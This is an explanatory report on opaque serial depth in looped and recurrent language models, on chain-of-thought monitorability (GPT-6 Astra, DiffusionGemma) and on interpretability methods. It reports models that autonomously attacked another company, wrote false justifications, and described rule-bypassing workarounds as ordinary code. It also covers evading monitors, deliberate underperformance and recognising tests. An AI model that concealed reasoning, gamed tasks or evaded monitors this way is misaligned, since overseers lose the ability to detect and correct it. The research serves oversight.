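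Coconut breaks the rule because it reasons with hidden states, which are not tokens. A model that reasons with newly invented tokens also breaks it, even though it still picks them one at a time from a list, as does a model that averages the embeddings of several words. Sheffield and colleagues also considered a developer who tries to get around the rule by training a network to translate hidden states into English and back, then inserting it between reasoning steps. The model would appear to think in English, but training would have turned the English into a code for the hidden states, so the text would not count as readable.

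Ordinary post-training does not affect the measure, so a garbled chain of thought still counts as readable. A model that revises a whole passage of text in each step can also count as readable, although Sheffield and colleagues suspect its reasoning would be harder to follow than ordinary writing.

### The formula and the survey

Sheffield and colleagues allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets one operation do more work. This brings the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 down from 4,490 to 1,954. The model is the same, so depths from the two methods should not be mixed. For a standard transformer, their figure is roughly

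depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. L is the number of layers, d the width of the hidden state and S the number of tokens in the text. A transformer with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 32 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 2,624.

A second loop doubles this, whereas doubling the width would raise it only to 2,752 and doubling the text length only to 2,656. The table adds two looped models from earlier in this section, calculated with the same formula and the longest texts in their training.

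| System | Layer applications between readable tokens | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Example transformer | 32 | 2,624 |
| The same with two loops | 64 | 5,248 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model, 32 loops | 132 | 10,700 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion weights, four loops | 192 | 14,800 |
| Example transformer with feedback over 1,000 steps | 32,000 | 2.6 million |

Among openly available models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none deeper than 17,000. Ouro comes close with only 2.6 billion weights, so a looped model's size is a poor guide to its depth. In the models they surveyed, depth grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If computing budgets continue to grow fivefold a year, depth would grow by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years, whereas adding a second loop would double it at once.

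Kimi K3's recurrent layers, a variant of Gated DeltaNet, give it more depth per layer than a standard transformer. They add far less depth than a GRU would because a parallel scan can merge their linear updates. This is true even if the software runs the layer one token at a time. Sheffield and colleagues consider the added depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

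Sheffield and colleagues call another high figure a flaw in their definition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which adds about 100 steps twice in each of its 61 layers, or about 12,200 in all. These steps use no learned weights and could not hide any reasoning. A company could explain such a case without revealing much about its model, but other cases may be harder to judge. The measure also does not detect when a group of deeply recurrent models switches from text to exchanging hidden states. The researchers suggest also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models performs without readable text in between.

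### How low a bound has to be

A depth of 2,624 may still be enough for reasoning that matters, even though it is far smaller than 2.6 million. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes this objection from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who raised it after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used loops. Irving had asked experts on circuits about arguments of this kind, and their shared view so far was that limiting depth achieves a lot only if the limit is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds (the post takes this to mean layers) "a fake bound".

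The theory behind the measure partly supports this objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a planning problem that, under widely held conjectures, circuits cannot solve if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Results like this describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't show that a circuit of depth 2,624 is unable to make a plan large enough to worry anyone. The base-2 logarithm of a 131,072-token text's length is only 17, far less than the model's depth.

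Fabien Roger, whom the same post also quotes, proposed a much higher threshold, under which an AI reasons mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in a row outside the text. Roger estimates that a single pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the threshold would allow 250 loops. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives about 8,000 operations for GPT-3's 96 layers, which would allow only 12. A threshold is therefore of little use unless everyone counts operations the same way. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

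The measure is more reliable as a warning of large changes. A design that multiplies depth by 1,000 removes most of the reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text, whatever depth turns out to be safe.

The depth of a looped model is harder to assess because the number of loops can change after training. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, worries that a company could truthfully report a low depth for a model whose loop count it could later increase. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with an average of 32 loops and also ran it with 64, which would raise its depth from about 10,700 to 21,000, above every model in the survey. Adding loops is useful only while the model keeps improving, and this has been a serious limit so far. Results on most of the tests in that experiment levelled off by 32 loops, and Ouro's developers could not train their model stably with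 eight. Sheffield and colleagues propose that developers track both the greatest depth they use in practice and the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well.

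## Architecture and the monitoring of written reasoning

Limits on hidden computation matter for safety because developers read a model's chain of thought to find out what it is doing. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

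### The argument from limited depth

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The argument from limited depth is that one pass through a transformer can perform only a limited number of dependent steps, so on a long task the model has to carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes. The model learned in pre-training to use tokens with the meanings they have in human writing, so a person or a monitoring program can follow those results.

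Suppose a calculation takes 10,000 dependent steps and one pass can do at most 100. The calculation needs at least 100 passes, so it has to go through written text at least 99 times. That minimum falls to 49 if loops double the number of steps per pass, and to zero with hidden-state feedback.

A task of 80 steps fits into a single pass in all three designs, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a file, may need very little reasoning. Better training can also let more tasks fit into one pass, because the network learns to do more useful work with the same layers.

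Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may leave out what influenced the answer. An article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes a test from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

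These results don't contradict the depth argument, since following a hint takes hardly any serial computation. But they mean a chain of thought can omit the one fact a monitor needs. The test may also be too strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures.

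A chain of thought can also mislead its reader. In a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI does not explain the difference or give the number of cases in its account of the test. Plausible explanations in the chain of thought may have led the monitor to overlook violations.

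### Measuring monitorability

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments, to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) sorts them into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
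- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests check something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, which the full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, calls g-mean², multiplies two rates:

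g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a hint influenced 100 answers and had no effect on another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.25. A low score can come from an uninformative chain of thought or from a poor monitor, so researchers have to look at individual cases to tell which.

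In almost every setting, monitors that saw the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning problems. Larger models do more computation per token, so the researchers expected more of their reasoning to stay out of the text. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it needed more computing power to generate the longer text, or was slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

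The larger models in this series were both deeper and wider, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of weights. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well.

A follow-up question can also help with monitoring. When the researchers asked a model about what it had done, its new chain of thought often contained information missing from the original. The answer alone was less useful.

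### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that part of GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. OpenAI's Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" and later said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Both claims can be true, because a model that loops its layers can have fewer of them.

OpenAI has nearly confirmed that Astra uses looping. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. But the training section of Astra's system card does not describe the architecture, and on 5 December draganover (2026) still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Outsiders do not know the number of loops or the share of layers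 in them.

The measurements are better supported. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' evaluations on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without encouraging either model to evade the monitor. Sol also served as the monitor.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
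| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from the length of Astra's reasoning. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. They often lack the evidence the monitor needs. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length.

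On two others it did not. In one of these, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra gave a seemingly unrelated reason in its chain of thought. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra also tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more openly called it a way of bypassing the rules. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

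Part of Astra's better score in the second row is a real improvement. For instance, on the health questions that included a patient's opinion, its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. Other gains came from mistakes by the monitor or disagreements with the grader, and do not mean that Astra had become more open.

OpenAI also tested Astra with written reasoning switched off. Astra could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks where it had to give a number immediately and could not include its working in the answer. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head".

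One measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is how long people need to do the tasks a model can complete. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons for frontier models working without a chain of thought. AISI's tests suggest that Astra's horizon without written reasoning may be about ten times as long as that of earlier models. OpenAI has no plans to offer users a setting without written reasoning, but a model that can do more without it has less need to write its reasoning down in ordinary use.

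Astra also has more control over the form of its written reasoning. In a test called CoT-Control, a model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. In adversarial tests, where the prompt encouraged models to evade monitoring, Astra evaded it more successfully than Sol.

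A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI cites results like this as a reason for releasing Astra. However, OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour in this test by judging the chain of thought, so some of the difference could reflect less informative reasoning from Astra.

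### What caused the change

OpenAI's system card and the outside researchers discuss different measurements, though they seem to disagree about architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control increased especially during reinforcement learning, and the company was still investigating why. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the fall in monitorability. They write that its cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor.

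In November, OpenAI published its own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki. It measures monitorability indirectly, through a model's ability without a chain of thought and its control over its chain of thought. Lower pre-training loss and some architectural changes improved ability without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

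The study therefore supports both positions. Training may explain Astra's control over its written reasoning, while architecture may have increased what it can do without written reasoning. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, but "some architectural changes" does not necessarily mean that loops had this effect in Astra. The system card complicates the explanation further, because Astra's control over its written reasoning and its ability to work without it rose together.

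Pachocki said in September that monitoring could become harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. One plausible reason is better pre-training. draganover argues from several sources that models with lower pre-training loss consistently do better without written reasoning, so a company that improved its pre-training and kept the same architecture should expect monitoring to become harder.

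Still, looping lowered the loss in some of the controlled comparisons, so a gain attributed to lower loss may be partly due to the loops. To separate the effect of looping from that of lower loss, researchers would need to compare looped and ordinary models with equal loss.

Pachocki's factor of two allows for a sizeable change in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If they had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessors. Ordinary scaling would take years to produce such an increase. But Astra could also be no deeper than GPT-4, since Pachocki gave only a range.

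A depth increase of at most about threefold does not obviously explain a tenfold increase in time horizon. But depth and time horizon need not rise in proportion, because a task that takes a person ten times as long may not require ten times as many dependent steps.

Small open models allow a more direct test. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size, layer count or total depth. It found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. However, the models also differed in training data and post-training, which could hide a real effect or create a false one.

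They then ran the Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. This is a cleaner test because the weights stay the same and only the depth changes. When the prompt encouraged concealment, more loops lowered monitorability on three of eight tasks, with no consistent fall on the other five. The models solved about as many problems as before on most tasks, so a general loss of ability does not explain the result.

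The experiment is limited because Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so it never learned to use eight. A model trained with more loops might learn to keep more of its reasoning out of the text. Both Ouro models are also small, and Wang and colleagues left out programming and agent tasks because they were too hard for open looped models. These results are evidence against the idea that looping automatically makes a model unreadable, but they provide little evidence about a model as capable as Astra.

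It is also unclear how much Astra's control over its reasoning matters in practice. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls the link between control and lower monitorability an open question. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's separate tests.

Post-training can raise or lower monitorability without changing the architecture. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested. Earlier training had made these models' reasoning harder to monitor by shortening it, teaching the model to get past a monitor, or using artificial documents.

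A combination of causes most plausibly explains Astra. Better pre-training probably lets it do more in each pass, extra depth may add to this, and reinforcement learning gave it more control over the text it still writes. Only OpenAI could run the controlled comparison needed to isolate the effect of depth.

### DiffusionGemma

In Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a large increase in apparent depth had little effect on monitorability. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, so a later word can influence an earlier one.

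Between revisions, the model passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the embeddings of the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If "dragon" has a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.4, the average includes both embeddings, though the visible text shows only one of the words. The model could therefore carry a calculation from one revision to the next in these averages without it appearing in the text.

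*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth if nobody can read what passes between revisions. The bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time, is 21,235, so DiffusionGemma appears to be 28.6 times as deep. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which cuts the figure to about a third.

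Engels and colleagues then tested whether the averages contained anything that people could not read. At each position, they kept only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Performance on mathematics, science and programming tests did not fall. The tokens they kept were mostly the word that finally appeared there, a similar word, or one that ended up nearby. If these tokens count as readable, the bound drops to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

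They also adapted Guan and colleagues' evaluations and found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4. This result is stronger evidence than the revised depth, because the depth depends on a judgement about what people can read. Sheffield and colleagues' rule does not count an average of several embeddings as readable text, so their measure would probably give DiffusionGemma the much higher depth. A high depth is a good reason to test how monitorable a model is, but it does not predict the result of the test.

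The finding may not apply to other designs. DiffusionGemma averages the embeddings of ordinary tokens, which keeps the averages close to words. Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer pass on hidden states without this restriction. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive reinforcement learning could make the information between revisions harder to read. Even readable guesses do not fully explain how the model reached its answer, because any of them can change at every revision.

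### Critics, defenders and disclosure

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Several other experts told Kahn they were more worried about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning. If one company uses a few loops, competitors may use more, until nobody can follow the models' reasoning. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models, and that strengthening it was a core goal of its research.

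OpenAI's broader defence is that monitoring is a second layer of protection and that safety depends mainly on a model's alignment. OpenAI expects monitors that see only actions to catch many highly destructive acts, but acknowledges that they are much less useful against deliberate underperformance, because the result can look the same as an honest failure. Losing the chain of thought would do the most damage to monitoring for deliberate underperformance.

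In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring has lost or will soon lose most of its value where it matters. He accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage attempts for now. OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activations.

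People on both sides of the dispute had already agreed on what companies should disclose. Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. According to TNW, the paper recommended that developers create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Astra's system card does much of the recommended reporting. OpenAI had also made it easier for others to run the same tests by releasing most of the datasets, along with code for the score, in April 2026 (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

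System cards usually appear when a model is ready for release, after the company has paid to train it. Developers could report opaque serial depth earlier. Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a model on text from a much deeper one, because the shallower model might pick up dangerous skills it could not have learned alone.

Knowing a model's depth would not reveal the effect of better pre-training, so draganover proposes that every leading company publish how its models' time horizons without a chain of thought change with pre-training loss, as OpenAI has done. If outsiders had these figures and the models' depths for several companies, they could check whether deeper models do more without written reasoning than their loss would predict.

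Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. According to TNW, the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples would be of limited help in judging a model that does most of its reasoning internally.

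Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, with detailed technical specifications. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. A standard that set the limit in advance and specified the tests would let outsiders check such a promise.

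## Reading the internals of recurrent networks and transformers

Developers who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can try to read its hidden states instead. Interpretability researchers study what a network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its output. They developed most of their recent tools on transformers, so a new architecture can seem hard to read either because of how it works or because nobody has adapted the tools to it yet.

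### The main tools and how to judge them

Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict some fact from a model's hidden state, such as whether a statement is true. In steering, they add a list of numbers (a steering vector) to the hidden state while the model runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely. In a causal intervention, they remove part of the hidden state, or replace it with the same part from a run on different text, and see how the output changes.

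A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, has one meaning, such as "Korean history". A dictionary can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses language models to write the labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label that works well on one collection of text may fail on another.

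Finding information in a hidden state does not show that the network uses it. A probe might recover the length of a sentence from numbers that have no effect on the next word the network predicts. If researchers claim that certain numbers make a model answer "Paris", then changing those numbers should change the answer as they predict, and changing unrelated numbers should not. The explanation also has to work on new text and account for most of the behaviour.

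### Readable units in recurrent networks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. Some memory cells had an obvious meaning. One changed steadily along each line, tracking how soon a line break was due. Another switched on inside quotation marks, and others followed comments or the nesting of code. Most cells had no clear meaning, and the evidence for those that did was mainly visual.

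Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) added a causal test in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple cut-off on this unit classified 92.3 per cent of a standard set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

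In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how the whole hidden state moved, because a network could spread sentiment over many units. As their networks read a review, the state moved mostly along a single line. Positive and negative words pushed it in opposite directions, and neutral words left it roughly where it was. If "great" moves the state from 0 to 0.5 and "dreadful" then moves it by −0.8, it ends at −0.3, and the network classifies the review as negative.

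These networks had a line of resting points, which let them store a running total, whereas the one-bit memory that Bengio and colleagues studied had only two points. Simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs all learned this solution, so the gates made little difference to the explanation, though adding up good and bad words is an unusually simple task.

### GRUs that store order by magnitude

Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and most probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions. Researchers read a concept by measuring how far the hidden state extends in its direction. The strong version of the hypothesis is that directions alone are enough to explain a network.

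In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in small GRUs. They chose GRUs over LSTMs because a GRU has only one state to intervene on. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then had to repeat them in order, with each output fed back in as the next input. GRUs with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, those with 64 units repeated 97 per cent, and larger ones made almost no mistakes.

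Csordás and colleagues first guessed that a network kept a separate set of directions in its state for each position. To test this, they froze the trained network and searched for those directions. They then replaced the part of the state for, say, position 3 with the same part from another sequence. If the guess was right, the network would repeat the original sequence with only its third token changed. This worked in large GRUs and failed completely in small ones. A second guess, that the network stored pairs of neighbouring tokens, explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

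In a large GRU, individual units closed their update gates sharply at different positions, and each kept the value it had at that moment. In a small GRU, all the update gates closed gradually together, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the last. This suggested that the small GRU used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, with the magnitude encoding its position.

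Suppose the state has two numbers, token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has the direction (0, 1), and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A B A then becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part belongs to A, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). B's part is now the largest, so the network outputs B and subtracts it, which leaves only the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

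A linear probe can't read the second token from the original state. The first number is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 if the second token is A, and 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 if it is B, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. The second number doesn't help, because it is always 1.11 minus the first.

To test the idea on real GRUs, the researchers learned a direction for each token and a scale for each position. To replace one token with another, they added the difference between the two tokens' directions, multiplied by the scale for that position. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

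| Edit | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same directions, different magnitudes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Fixing the scaling terms in advance cut the 64-unit network's accuracy from 87 to 21 per cent, so most of that accuracy depended on the learned scales.

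The last column shows that a successful causal test doesn't by itself identify the mechanism. In the largest GRU, edits based on separate directions and edits based on magnitude both succeed nearly every time. Csordás and colleagues think the magnitude edit works there because large networks also close their gates in order, and the edit can imitate this closely enough.

They also trained probes on the 64-unit network. A linear probe and a small neural network trained to read the whole sequence at once both failed, while probes that removed each token before reading the next succeeded. An auditor who used only the first two might have concluded that the network no longer stored the sequence.

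Magnitude codes work well when the network replays a list in order, but are of little use when it needs an item from the middle. They dominated only in networks with too few units to easily give each combination of token and position its own direction, such as 64 units for about 300 combinations. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models have a similar shortage of space, since they pack a huge number of features into a fairly small residual stream, but they did not test this.

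### Attention weights as explanations

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the idea that attention weights, which the network itself computes for each word, offer an easier explanation of its output. The paper studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, which classified texts or answered questions. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when the word was removed. Jain and Wallace could also find very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

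One reason is that the hidden state at each word already contains information about its neighbours. In the review "a dreadful film", the states at "dreadful" and "film" might both carry a sentiment of −0.9. Moving most of the attention from one word to the other would leave the weighted average the same but change which word appears to explain the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one text at a time, while a real network has to produce the weights for every text with the same learned parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give similar predictions with different attention. They partly succeeded, but the resulting weights were less useful when a simpler network had to rely on them. On some of the tasks, a network with equal weights on every word did about as well,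 so those tasks could not show much about attention.

The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Attention weights can give a plausible account of a decision even when other accounts are possible. For safety work, an attention map is a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to test them by changing the attention weights or the values and seeing what happens.

### Induction heads

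Induction heads are a much stronger case, because researchers can explain what several parts of the network do together. They continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and later repeats the word "Captain", and treat each word as one token. The transformer predicts "Okafor" as follows:

1. In an early layer, a head at "Okafor" attends to the token just before it and writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Captain".
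2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Captain" forms a query for tokens that came after "Captain".
3. The key at "Okafor" now contains that information, so the query matches it and most of the attention goes there.
4. The head copies the identity of "Okafor" into the residual stream at the second "Captain", which raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token.

The induction head needs the output of the earlier head, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot build this circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that in transformers with two or more layers, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. One-layer models showed no such sudden improvement. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key also included part of the previous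 token's key, which does the earlier head's job. With this change, one-layer models also improved suddenly.

In small models, removing the induction heads also removed much of the ability to learn from the text, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that the jump in this ability is visible as a bump in the training loss and that many circuits recur in models of different sizes.

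The induction circuit uses attention to search a record of earlier tokens. A purely recurrent network has no such record, so this circuit cannot explain its behavior. The lack of a record is also consistent with the network's difficulty with copying.

### Circuit tracing

Finding induction heads took a lot of manual work on one narrow behaviour. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, presents a more general method for tracing the steps behind a particular output. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the transformer's feedforward networks. At each layer, it reads the residual stream, represents it with a small number of active features, and uses them to imitate the outputs of the feedforward networks in that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers then build an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature influences other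 features and the final output. The paper demonstrates the method on an 18-layer language model.

The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on 50 per cent of prompts. The method also fixes attention patterns at their values from the original run, so the graph can show what an induction head copied but not why it attended to that token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

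A more serious problem is that the substitute can produce the right output through different steps than the original model. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Because a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, it may learn a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", skipping "Texas". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of error in a toy network whose true circuit is known. The usual training penalty on active features can encourage the error, because the shortcut uses fewer of them. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

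A graph that merges several dependent steps into one would mislead people monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, because it would make that reasoning look shallower than it is.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary text in place of a dictionary of features. They make two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the squared difference:

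error = average of ‖h − reconstruction from the text‖²

The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, because the verbalizer otherwise produces nonsense. After the main training, the reconstructions explain only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the hidden states.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its hidden state at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested the model had already picked its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the hidden state. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

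The method has also helped with safety audits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an AI auditor had to explain the strange behaviour of a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with these autoencoders and in under 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

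In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised the test in 16 per cent of cases, though this never appeared in its text. The rate was under 1 per cent in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check such results against the model's true beliefs, but they found that the rate rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. They also found that more realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. They recommend using it to compare situations, not as the probability that a model believes someone is testing it.

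The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and so were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens. Readers can easily check claims about the input against the text, but they have no similarly easy way to check claims about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the hidden state did not contain.

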